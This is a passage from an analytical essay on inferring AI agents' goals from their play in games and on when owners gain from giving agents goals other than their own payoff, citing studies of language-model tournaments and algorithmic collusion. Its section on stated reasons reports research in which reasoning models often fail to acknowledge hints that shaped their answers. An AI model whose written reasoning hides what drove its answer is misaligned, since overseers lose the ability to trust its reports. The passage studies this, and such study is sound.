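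Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest account of an agent's behaviour favours the wrong answers, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and planner. An account in which the agent has no preferences and the planner always outputs the observed policy is about as simple as the policy itself. So is one in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does. A realistic account, with an ordinary goal and particular biases, takes a longer program. Reversing the goal and making the planner minimise instead of maximise also gives another account of the same behaviour, with a program of about the same length. The argument depends on which programming languages count as reasonable, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

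The paper is about human preferences, where the planner is unknown. Researchers have more evidence about an artificial agent's planner, since they can read its program. With a Q-learner, for example, they know how estimates become choices, so they can look for errors in the estimates. Training a large neural network does not reveal its planner in this way.

### Beliefs and equilibria

To infer a player's goal from its behaviour in a game, an observer also has to account for its beliefs about the other players. A selfish player who defects against a tit-for-tat partner may be impatient, or may wrongly expect the partner to defect anyway. A game can also have many equilibria, so two selfish players may always defect even though both would prefer mutual cooperation, and their play is not evidence that they like the outcome.

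Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how little we can infer from one equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who expects to be alone does better to hunt a hare. If we see both hunt the stag, we learn only that neither would gain by switching to the hare while the other stays. This observation doesn't restrict the payoffs when both hunt hares. It also fits a game in which hunting the stag is best whatever the other hunter does, and the hunters have no coordination problem.

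*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) notes that payoffs of zero everywhere again fit any play, because nobody can gain by changing anything. Rather than pick one payoff that fits, *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) studies how much data an observer needs to estimate the whole set. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) in effect run the best-deviation test backwards, looking for payoffs under which the players could have gained little, in total, by each deviating alone. In simulated markets, their estimates stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent observations, where older methods failed. Their method makes the inference more robust to small errors, but the observer must still decide in advance which kinds of payoff to consider.

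Players can even behave alike when they evaluate the same payoffs differently. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated players who maximise expected payoff alongside players who follow prospect theory, a model of human choice in which losses weigh more than gains. In some games, the two types of player were barely distinguishable by their behaviour.

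### Three players who cooperate for different reasons

Suppose that three players each meet a grim-trigger partner in a long game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0.

The selfish player maximises its own return at γ = 0.9 and knows its partner's policy. As calculated earlier, a selfish player cooperates with grim trigger if γ is at least 1/3. The altruistic player considers only the current round, but adds half of its partner's payoff to its own. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so any weight of at least 1/3 on the partner's payoff is enough for it to cooperate. The copier plays tit-for-tat, a rule that doesn't use payoffs.

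All three cooperate in every round. The table shows what each would do if something changed, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Test | Selfish | Altruistic | Copier | Who stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | C | C | C | Nobody |
| **Announced last round, after mutual cooperation** | D | C | C | Selfish |
| **One-shot game** | D | C | C | Selfish |
| **Partner always cooperates** | D | C | C | Selfish |
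| **Reward for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2.9** | D | C | C | Selfish |
| **Reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 4 to 5** | C | D | C | Altruistic |
| **Partner has just defected and always will** | D | C | D | Altruistic |

In the two tests that change the payoffs, the partner still plays grim trigger. When mutual defection pays 2.9, the selfish player gets 4 + 0.9 × 29 = 30.1 by defecting at once, slightly more than the 30 it gets by cooperating. When exploitation pays 5, the selfish player still gets only 14 by defecting, so it cooperates. The altruistic player defects because it now values defecting at 5 and cooperating at 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

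An announced last round, a one-shot game and an unconditional cooperator each distinguish the selfish player from the altruist and the copier, but not the altruist from the copier. An experimenter who ran only these three tests might conclude that a copier cares about its partner. A partner who defects distinguishes the two, because the altruist keeps cooperating (0 + 2 is more than 1 + 0.5) while the copier retaliates.

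The results depend on the numbers chosen. When the payoff for exploitation is 5, a player that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.7 would keep cooperating, since the minimum weight for cooperation is then 2/3. A selfish player with γ = 0.4 would defect, because the minimum discount factor for cooperation rises to 1/2. One payoff change can therefore rule out a range of weights or discount factors, but it usually can't rule out a motive entirely.

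An agent's play also depends on its beliefs about its partner. Suppose the selfish player doesn't know whether its partner is an unconditional cooperator or a grim-trigger player. Defecting returns 40 against the unconditional cooperator and 13 against the grim-trigger player, while cooperating returns 30 against both. If the player puts the chance of grim trigger above 10/27, or about 37%, it will cooperate for ever even with an unconditional cooperator it could safely exploit, and its play will look exactly like the altruist's.

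Many trained agents can't be given all these tests. A pricing agent that observes only yesterday's prices can't be told that today is the last day. The easiest test for such agents is to change the partner.

### Pricing agents with new rivals

Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents at first lost most of their profit when they met agents from other training sessions. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found that high prices consistently broke down when agents met rivals they had not trained with. The agents played the equilibrium of a single round instead. Limiting the strategies available to the agents made high prices more robust, because the agents could adapt less closely to one rival.

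An agent that worked out a new best response to each rival would presumably have done better, so the drop in profit counts against the idea that these agents pursue profit flexibly. It is weaker evidence that they pursue something else. A Q-learner still picks the action with the highest estimated return, but its estimates describe returns against its old rival and are wrong for the new one.

Researchers could let the agents keep learning and see whether profits recover. A recovery would show that training still selects for profit. They could also compute the best response to the new rival and see in which situations the agent departs from it. If the agent erred mostly in situations it had rarely met, the likely cause would be poor estimates. A habit such as undercutting every rival by a fixed amount would instead produce the same error in familiar and unfamiliar situations.

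### Language models in tournaments

Researchers can give a language model most of the tests above without retraining it, because the prompt can describe a new horizon or payoff table. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, mostly alongside ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and the prompt stated this chance.

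The probability that the match continues acts as a discount factor. With these payoffs, a selfish player should cooperate with an opponent playing grim trigger if that probability is at least 1/2. The probability was 0.9 and 0.75 in the two longer settings and 0.25 in the shortest, so a score-maximising player would defect only in the shortest.

| Share of moves that were cooperative | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
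|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |

Gemini's play changed as score maximisation predicts, while GPT-4o mini's did not. But Gemini did not always play a best response. In the 10% setting, it cooperated in only about 70% of its moves against grim trigger. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have done so, which lowers its score in a long match.

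GPT-4o mini's reaction to being exploited suggests that it is less altruistic than it might seem. In the 10% setting, it cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation but only 16% of the time after its partner had exploited it. Gemini's figures were 99% and 3%. In long matches, both models behaved roughly like grim trigger, and they differed clearly only when the horizon was shorter. These responses also varied with the opponents. In a tournament where most opponents were other language models, GPT-4o mini cooperated after 47% of the rounds in which it had been exploited, and Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, after 63%.

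All three are small models, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The prompt also told every model to maximise its total score, which is a larger problem for inferring their goals. The models had not trained on that score, and the tournament did not change their weights. High-scoring strategies received more copies in the next phase, but this only selected among existing players. Gemini's switch to defection is therefore good evidence that it could follow the instruction, but we can't infer from it what Gemini would aim at without such an instruction.

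*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) shows how easily an instruction can be confused with an effect of the game. Tonini and Galke split six copies of a model into two teams and ran three kinds of tournament. In the first, every player met every other and teams played no role. In the second, players met only members of the other team. In the third, they met everyone and the teams competed. The prompts called the moves "action a" and "action b" to avoid hinting at cooperation. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, cooperated in 21%, 13% and 43% of its moves respectively, and the Qwen model in 22%, 23% and 32%.

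The researchers attribute the rise in the last tournament to the combination of repeated play and rivalry between teams. But the goal stated in the prompt also changed, from the highest personal score in the first tournament to the highest group score in the second and both in the third. A model that simply followed the prompt would also cooperate more with teammates in the third. Separating the two explanations would require changing the tournament while keeping the instruction the same, and changing the instruction while keeping the tournament the same.

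Their measure of one-shot cooperation has a similar weakness. It records the first move against an unknown opponent, but the two players may then play many more rounds, so a selfish player who expects retaliation might also cooperate on that move.

Another possible test is to change the opponent's strategy in the middle of a match, as Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) did in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. Their table shows the best model adjusting after 3.7 rounds and people after 5.4, but elsewhere the paper describes the models as slower than people. The comparison would be uncertain even without this inconsistency, because there were only ten human participants. Fast adjustment would also fit both a selfish player and a copier.

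Researchers could test directly for a trained goal by varying the training and the instruction separately. They could train one copy of a model on its own payoff and another on the sum of both players' payoffs, then test each copy with an instruction to maximise its own score, an instruction to maximise the joint score, and no instruction. If the copies differed only when they had no instruction, training would have changed their default behaviour. If a copy kept pursuing the reward it was trained on despite a contrary instruction, that would be much stronger evidence of a learned goal.

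### What a model's stated reasons show

Payne and Alloui-Cros also asked the models to explain each move before making it, and collected almost 32,000 explanations. Two other language models classified a tenth of them. The two classifiers agreed 84% of the time on whether an explanation mentioned how long the match might last. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models' reasoning was instrumental in their decisions.

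Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. In the 75% setting, Gemini almost always defected and mentioned the horizon in 146 of the 148 explanations on which the classifiers agreed, so there is almost nothing to compare. In the 10% setting, it cooperated 87% of the time when it mentioned the horizon and 85% when it didn't. For GPT-4o mini in the 75% setting, the comparison rests on ten explanations.

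GPT-4o mini's explanations also leave its motive open. In one, it noted the 75% chance that the match would end, then chose to cooperate on the grounds that this might build trust if the game continued. The model may be aiming for a high score and handling probabilities badly, or it may prefer cooperation and have produced the reason afterwards. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since the explanation fits both a mistaken belief and an unusual goal.

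Changing what a model reads gives better evidence. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play ten rounds of a game in which players contribute to a common pool and can pay to punish each other. Some groups first played shorter games, mainly ones that reward defection, and then read lessons that another model had drawn from those games. These groups earned an average of 153.6, while groups that went straight to the final game earned 211.7. Groups that played the same shorter games but read neutral advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1.

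The explanations changed along with the play. The researchers found what they call learned pessimism in 62% of the explanations by models given the strategic lessons, and in fewer than 5% of those by models given neutral advice. One model justified defecting in the first round by saying that mutual defection was likely to dominate, as in an earlier game. So the stated reasons did reflect something that affected the models' behaviour, mainly an expectation about the other players. Someone who saw only the contributions might have concluded that the lessons had made the models more selfish.

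A model's explanation can also leave out what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When models used a hint, the rate at which their written reasoning acknowledged it was often below 20%. A stated reason is therefore a useful hypothesis about a model's motive, and it becomes evidence when it predicts what the model does after the experimenter changes the factor it mentions.

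### Measuring goal-directedness

One can also ask how strongly an agent's behaviour is directed at a given goal, rather than which goal it has. A common approach assumes that the agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions. With two actions, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better one equals the difference in payoff divided by a temperature τ. At a low temperature, the agent nearly always takes the better action, and at a very high one, it chooses almost at random.

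Suppose an agent defects in 90% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting earns 1 more. Since the logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is about 2.2, its temperature, which measures how randomly it chooses, is 1/2.2, or about 0.46. But if it valued every payoff ten times as highly, a temperature of 4.6 would predict the same play. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) proves that an observer cannot distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake. The paper studies two-player zero-sum games and resolves the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the rewards. If the observer fixes the wrong size, the method still recovers the relative importance of different features of the game, so it is more reliable for showing what an agent cares about than how strongly it cares.

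*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by how much better we can predict its actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. On a measure of this kind, the three cooperating players above would all get the highest possible score for pursuing their own payoff if they only met grim trigger. The copier would get it too, although its rule takes no account of payoffs. The score is informative only if the tests include situations where the possible goals would lead to different actions.

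*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) estimates what a language model can do from its performance on parts of a task, then checks how fully the model uses those abilities to pursue a goal given in the prompt. Most of the models tested did not use them fully. The measure helps to distinguish a model that lacks the ability to do a task from one that has the ability but doesn't fully use it. Like the tournaments, though, it concerns a goal that someone has just stated.

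Looking inside a network can rule out some explanations that behaviour leaves open. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, but was not programmed to plan. They found representations of where the agent would later move and push boxes, and when they altered these representations, its actions changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the agent plans rather than relying only on fixed reactions.

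A plan doesn't reveal why the agent pursues its result, though. A representation of value also doesn't necessarily guide behaviour. The CoinRun agent's critic assigned value to a location, but its actor had learned to move right. Researchers therefore need to change a representation and see what the agent does, as in the Sokoban study.

The same method could separate the selfish player from the copier without changing the game. A selfish player has to represent, in some form, that its partner would retaliate, whereas a copier needs only the partner's last move. If researchers could find and suppress that representation, the selfish player should start to defect and the copier should keep cooperating. An altruist would also keep cooperating, so to tell it from a copier, researchers would still need to see how the player treats a partner who defects.

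## When does it pay to give an agent a goal other than one's own payoff?

An owner who cares only about her own profit may earn more from an agent with a different goal, such as an altruistic one that gives up some of its own payoff in a prisoner's dilemma to raise its partner's. This is because the other players react to the agent and may treat it differently if its goal is different. If nobody reacted to the agent, and it could find the best policy for any goal, she could do no better than to give it her own goal.

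The same question arises for evolution, with fitness in place of profit. In both cases a selector keeps or copies agents according to one payoff, while the agents pursue a different one. An agent with a different goal loses some of the selector's payoff, because it no longer picks the highest-payoff action given what the others are doing. The goal is worth having only if the others' response more than makes up for that loss.

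### Preferences that partners can see

Economists have mostly studied this question by asking which preferences evolution would select. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992, individuals inherit preferences instead of strategies. Preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences spread (Wang and Wu, 2026, *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*).

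Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with fitness payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Selfish players always defect. The others feel guilty if they defect on a cooperator, and this guilt is as bad for them as losing 2. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 2 to them, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but they still prefer to defect against a defector. These conditional cooperators make up a share s of the population.

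If players can see each other's preferences, conditional cooperators cooperate with each other and defect against selfish players. They have to treat all partners alike when preferences are hidden, and the average fitness values in the table assume that they then cooperate with everyone.

| | Conditional cooperators | Selfish players |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible preferences** | 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s | 1 |
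| **Hidden preferences** | 3s | 4s + (1 − s) = 1 + 3s |

When agents can see each other's preferences, conditional cooperators do better however few they are. Their guilt does them no harm, because they never exploit anyone, and it lets others like them see that cooperation is safe. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) describes an observed preference as an effective commitment.

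When players cannot see each other's preferences, guilt-prone players who cooperate earn exactly 1 less than selfish players, so their share of the population, s, falls. Guilt-prone players value cooperating at 3s and defecting at 2s + (1 − s) = 1 + s, so once s drops below 1/2, they prefer to defect too. Everyone then earns 1, and selection no longer acts on guilt. Some players may keep the preference without it affecting what they do.

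Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved in *Evolution of Preferences* that, in two-player games generally, a stable outcome must be efficient if players can see each other's preferences. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with fitness payoffs, and every strict equilibrium of that game is stable. The stable outcome of the prisoner's dilemma with hidden preferences is therefore mutual defection.

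An argument that Robson called the secret handshake explains why visible preferences lead to efficiency. In a population of defectors, newcomers can defect against the residents and cooperate with each other. They earn 1 + 2s while the residents earn 1, so mutual defection is not stable.

The handshake works even if players rarely see each other's preferences. Suppose each player sees its partner's preferences with probability p, and newcomers cooperate only when they recognise a fellow newcomer. Two newcomers then average 1 − p + 3p = 1 + 2p. If newcomers make up a share s of the population, they earn 1 + 2ps overall, which is more than 1 for any p above zero. Players who value all outcomes equally could follow this rule without acting against their preferences. Tu and Juang give a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is also unstable for any p above zero.

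### Mistaken and imitated signals

This result assumes that whatever players observe about each other is accurate. Suppose newcomers recognise each other with probability r, but also mistake a resident for a newcomer with probability f. If s is the newcomers' share of the population, they earn 1 + 2rs − f(1 − s) and residents earn 1 + 3fs. If r is 95% and f is 5%, newcomers do better than residents only once they make up about 3% of the population. If r is 80% and f is 20%, they need about 17%, and at 60% and 40% they always do worse. A few newcomers arriving in a large population would therefore die out in all three cases. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows more generally that if the signal players receive about each other is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often they receive it.

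Deliberate imitation is a more serious problem. Suppose a share m of the population is selfish but looks like a conditional cooperator. The real cooperators earn 1 + 2s − m and the imitators earn 1 + 3s, so the imitators always do better and spread. With s = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the cooperators earn 1.9, the imitators 2.5 and the openly selfish players 1.

An owner who wants to benefit from a visibly cooperative agent needs a signal that a selfish agent can't easily copy. She could publish her agent's code, but rivals would also have to believe that it is the code she runs.

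### Meeting one's own kind

Hidden cooperators can also survive if they meet each other more often than they would by chance, for example because relatives or neighbours mostly deal with one another. Biologists and economists call this assortment. Suppose a player meets its own type with probability σ (sigma) and a random member of the population otherwise. Unconditional cooperators then earn 3σ + 3(1 − σ)s and selfish players earn 1 + 3(1 − σ)s. The difference is 3σ − 1, so cooperators do better when σ is above 1/3. With no assortment (σ = 0), the result is the same as for hidden preferences in the table.

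Alger and Weibull asked in 2013 which preferences evolution favours under these conditions. Their answer is a type they call Homo moralis, which values action x against a partner's action y at

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

where π is the material payoff and κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1. The first term is the player's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does, which Alger and Weibull connect with Kant's ethics. At κ = 0 the player is selfish.

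In the prisoner's dilemma, under this formula, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4(1 − κ) + κ = 4 − 3κ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1. In both cases, cooperating is better when κ is above 1/3, and the player is indifferent when κ is exactly 1/3.

According to Wang and Wu, Alger and Weibull's central result is that Homo moralis succeeds in evolution when its moral weight κ equals the degree of assortment σ. This is why the thresholds for κ and σ are both 1/3. When κ = σ, the formula gives the expected payoff to a player whose partner takes the same action with probability σ. Evidential decision theory treats a game against a copy in a similar way, although here the preference comes from selection rather than from reasoning about copies.

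Assortment can also arise from the players' own choices. Wang and Wu let players pick their partners and agree on how to play, and two players can leave their current partners if both would do better together. Neither pure selfishness nor caring only about the joint payoff is safe in this model, because selfish players may get stuck with inefficient play and players who care only about the joint payoff accept unfair shares.

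If players can see each other's preferences, those who put efficient play first and their own share second avoid both problems. So do what Wang and Wu call parochial efficient types, who maximise the joint payoff with partners of their own type and place no value on dealings with anyone else.

If players cannot see each other's preferences, only the parochial types keep their advantage. A player who cares about its own share may stay in a bad match because a new partner could be worse. A parochial player loses nothing by leaving, since it places no value on a match with another type. The model assumes that players can find new partners without losing any payoff. It also restores cooperation through a preference that many designers would not want in an agent.

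### Selection among learning rules

Players in these models know from the start how to pursue their preferences. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) let selection act on how players learn. Their players remember one round of a repeated game and keep considering small random changes to their strategies. A selfish learner adopts any change that raises its own payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

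The alternative rule, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), mostly adopts changes that raise the sum of the players' payoffs when those payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart.

In most of the prisoner's dilemmas tested, a player could give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other player 2. (Giving 3 instead of 2, with each player also receiving 1 every round, would produce the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.) Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. When one player used FMTL, most pairs ended in cooperation.

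In the simulations that start from mutual defection, both players earn the same at first, so the FMTL learner looks for a higher total payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. If the opponent takes advantage, a gap opens between their payoffs, and the learner drops changes that widen it. It tends to end up with a strategy that cooperates more after the opponent has cooperated than after it has defected. Once this difference is large enough, cooperating raises the selfish opponent's own payoff, so the opponent learns to cooperate too.

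The opponent only has to try cooperating and find that this increases its reward. It doesn't have to see or understand the other player's goal. Hidden goals lose their advantage in a single encounter between strangers, but here the same two players interact long enough to adapt to each other's behaviour.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete, with each rule spreading according to the payoffs its users earned. The outcome depended on how long players had learned before their payoffs counted. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won, because FMTL's early generosity had not yet raised its users' payoffs. With somewhat more steps, either rule could win if it was already common enough. After about 60 steps, FMTL took over even from a small initial share. A supplier who compared pricing agents after a few nights of training could therefore discard the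 ones that would have earned most in the long run.

Both of FMTL's aims were necessary. A learner that aimed only to raise the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish opponent defected. When a learner aimed only to narrow the gap between the players' payoffs, the payoffs were equal but low. Combining fairness with selfishness worked about as well as selfishness alone.

Selfish learning survived in games where selfish pairs already reached the highest total payoff, even if they divided it unequally. FMTL made the shares more equal in these games, but selection was based on average payoffs, so this gave it no advantage. The simulations compared only a few rules, so they don't show that FMTL could resist a rule designed to exploit it. FMTL also requires both players' payoffs, and a firm may not know its rival's.

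McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without being told that their opponent was a computer program. Participants earned the most money by cooperating in every round against both of the programs compared, one generous and one extortionate. Doing so led to equal payoffs with the generous program but gave the extortionate one a much larger share. People cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds against either program. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% with the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer, which suggests that those who didn't know had been giving up money out of concern for fairness.

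### Misreporting to one's own agent

An owner can choose a different goal for her agent without waiting for selection to produce one. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who enter their costs or values into software that then plays a repeated game for them. The software minimises regret for the payoffs implied by those entries, and users are free to enter false ones.

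One of their examples, with the numbers scaled up, fits the two paint shops. Suppose each shop decides every morning how many tins to bring to market. The price in pounds is 60 minus the total number of tins, and each tin costs the shop £30. If an agent believes each tin costs £x and its rival brings q tins, it does best by bringing (60 − x − q)/2. If both owners report their true cost, each agent settles on 10 tins, the price is £40 and each shop makes £100 a day.

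Now one owner tells her agent that a tin costs £24. Her agent brings more tins, which lowers the price, so the rival's agent finds it best to bring fewer. They settle on 14 and 8 tins at a price of £38. At her true cost, the owner who lied makes £8 a tin, or £112 in total, and her rival makes £64.

Her gain comes entirely from the rival's reaction. If the rival had kept bringing 10 tins, her agent would have settled on 13, the price would have been £37, and she would have made only £91. Her agent can't find this improvement by itself, because a regret-minimising agent takes the rival's behaviour as given.

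The other owner has the same reason to lie. The table shows daily profits in pounds, with the row owner's first.

| | Other owner reports £30 | Other owner reports £24 |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner reports £30** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **Owner reports £24** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

The owners are now in a prisoner's dilemma, in which telling one's agent the truth is the cooperative choice. If one owner tells the truth, the other does best by reporting £22.50, which brings in £112.50. When both lie, they settle at £24, where neither can gain by changing their report alone. Each then makes £72, instead of the £100 they would each make if both told the truth. Their customers benefit, since the price falls from £40 to £36.

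Misreporting does not always hurt the owners. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both owners misreport in equilibrium and both do better than if they had told the truth. In games like matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, each owner can gain by lying alone, but if both lie in equilibrium, they earn exactly what they would have earned by telling the truth.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an owner can't gain by giving her agent a goal other than her own payoff. She could make her agent cooperate by misstating the payoffs, but the rival's regret-minimising agent would still learn to defect, because defecting pays more whatever her agent does. A different goal helps only if it changes what the rival's agent learns to do.

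### Choosing how much an agent explores

Owners can also influence a rival's agent by changing how their own agent learns, without changing its reward. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) analyses two owners who each choose how often their memoryless Q-learner explores. These agents can fall into the spontaneous coupling described earlier, in which they cooperate most of the time without any threat of punishment.

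Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium between the owners, both earn more than they would if their agents always played the equilibrium of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means more than 1 per round. The proof uses each owner's option to turn off her agent's exploration. If only the rival's agent explores, both agents eventually prefer to defect, but the rival's still sometimes cooperates by accident. At an exploration rate of 10%, it cooperates in 5% of rounds, so the owner whose agent doesn't explore earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 and her rival earns 0.95. If neither agent explores, some starting estimates lock them into cooperation and the rest give them at least 1 on average. An owner who earned only 1 could therefore do better by turning off exploration, so no such outcome is an equilibrium.

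Simulations of the prisoner's dilemma and a pricing game also showed equilibria in which both agents explore more than is best for the two owners together. An agent that explores more discovers sooner that defecting raises its payoff, and exploits its partner until the partner discovers this too. This tempts each owner to raise her agent's exploration rate, which shortens the periods of mutual cooperation. If she raises it too far, cooperation disappears, which limits how far she wants to raise it.

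### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

Even when nobody reacts to an agent's goal, a reward other than one's own payoff can help if the agent is a poor learner or planner. Kolumbus and Nisan mention that reinforcement learning researchers have long known that a "wrong" reward can improve results. Singh, Lewis and Barto studied this as the optimal reward problem, in which a designer looks for the reward that makes a particular learner score highest on the designer's measure of success. The measure itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward can never score lower than it does. If the learner always found the best policy for its reward, no other reward could score higher than the measure itself, at least in an environment that does not react to the reward.

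A short-sighted learner can earn more in the prisoner's dilemma if it trains on a reward other than its own payoff. Suppose that its owner wants it to earn as much as possible over a long game against a partner who plays tit-for-tat. A policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 that trains on its own payoff learns to defect and earns 1 a round. If its reward also includes half of the partner's payoff, it learns to cooperate, for the same reason as the altruistic player in the previous section, and earns 3 a round. The added reward makes up for the learner's disregard of future payoffs. Against a partner who always defects, however, the same reward would lower its earnings from 1 to 0 a round.

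A goal can make up for a crude decision rule in a similar way. *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) simulated players of 50,000 randomly generated two-player, two-action games. Some players had no idea how likely their partner was to take either action, and chose the action with the best worst case.

Suppose that in a stag hunt the stag is worth 10 to each hunter if both hunt it and nothing to one who hunts it alone, while a hare is always worth 1. A player who maximises its worst-case payoff will hunt the hare. A player who minimises its worst-case regret will hunt the stag, where regret is the gap between what it got and the most it could have got given its partner's action. Hunting the stag risks a regret of 1, while hunting the hare risks a regret of 9.

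Across all the games, cautious players averaged 6.63 against each other when they minimised regret and 6.47 when they pursued their own payoff. Galeazzi and Franke prove that among cautious players with one of four goals (own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, the difference between them, or low regret), only the regret goal is evolutionarily stable. The advantage comes from the cautious decision rule, because players who assign probabilities to their partner's actions make the same choices whether they maximise expected payoff or minimise expected regret.

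### Rewards for the group's sake

Designers may also change the reward because they care about the group. An intrinsic reward is computed by the agent's own program and replaces or supplements the game's payoff. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) defines several for Q-learners. A utilitarian agent receives the sum of both payoffs. A deontological agent, which is meant to follow a duty, loses a fixed amount when it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round. Other agents receive a reward for equal payoffs or for each act of cooperation.

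These rewards can favour different behaviour. The reward for equality is as high after mutual defection as after mutual cooperation, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer cooperation, as with the learners above that only narrowed the gap. An agent rewarded for every act of cooperation can be exploited. Tennant and colleagues note that prosocial agents in earlier studies were exploited when they met agents of other types, as the language models trained on the sum of payoffs were.

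When a designer uses an outer loop to search for a good intrinsic reward, the result depends on how the loop scores the agents. Suppose each agent inherits a weight on its partner's payoff, learns without memory, and meets random partners. Agents with a weight above 1/3 learn to cooperate with everyone, and the rest learn to defect. If the outer loop copies agents with high payoffs of their own, weights above 1/3 disappear, because cooperators again earn 3s while defectors earn 1 + 3s. These weights can persist if copies of the same agent meet often enough (σ above 1/3), or if the outer loop copies whole groups according to their total payoff.

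Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried moral rewards on a version of Google's Gemma language model with about 2 billion parameters. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, mainly against tit-for-tat. The prompt showed the payoffs and the previous moves, and labelled the actions "action1" and "action2".

| Reward in training | What the model learned against tit-for-tat |
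|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | To defect |
| **Sum of both payoffs** | Mutual cooperation |
| **−3 for defecting on a cooperator** | Almost never to defect on a cooperator, and to cooperate generally |
| **Own payoff, with the same penalty** | Not to defect on a cooperator, but to defect about half the time overall |

The model trained on its own payoff earned a poor payoff, because cooperation earns more against tit-for-tat in a long game. We would expect this if training credited each move only with the reward from its own round, as in the example of the short-sighted learner. In that case, an owner who wanted only points would have done better to train the model on the sum of both players' payoffs.

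The combined reward's effect on a short-sighted learner is also easy to work out. Defecting always gains the learner 1, but the learner loses 3 if the partner cooperated on the last move. So its best policy is to copy the partner's last move, which protects it from steady exploitation.

Moral rewards also partly undid selfish training. Tennant and colleagues trained some models on their own payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. These models cooperated less during training than models given only the moral reward, but the two groups played similarly in later tests.

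### What transferred to other games

The researchers then tested the models on four other games, against an opponent that moved at random, with the actions relabelled "action3" and "action4". The model trained on the penalty alone followed its rule in all four games. It almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and mostly defected against one that had just defected.

The model trained on the sum of both players' payoffs cooperated almost regardless of the game or the opponent's last move. This was a mistake in a game where the total is highest when both players choose the action labelled as defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always raises the total, so aiming for a high total and cooperating out of habit would look the same in training. The model seems to have learned the habit, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

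This model may have learned an even simpler habit of choosing the lower-numbered label, which stood for cooperation in both training and testing. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests that training had tied the behaviour partly to the labels.

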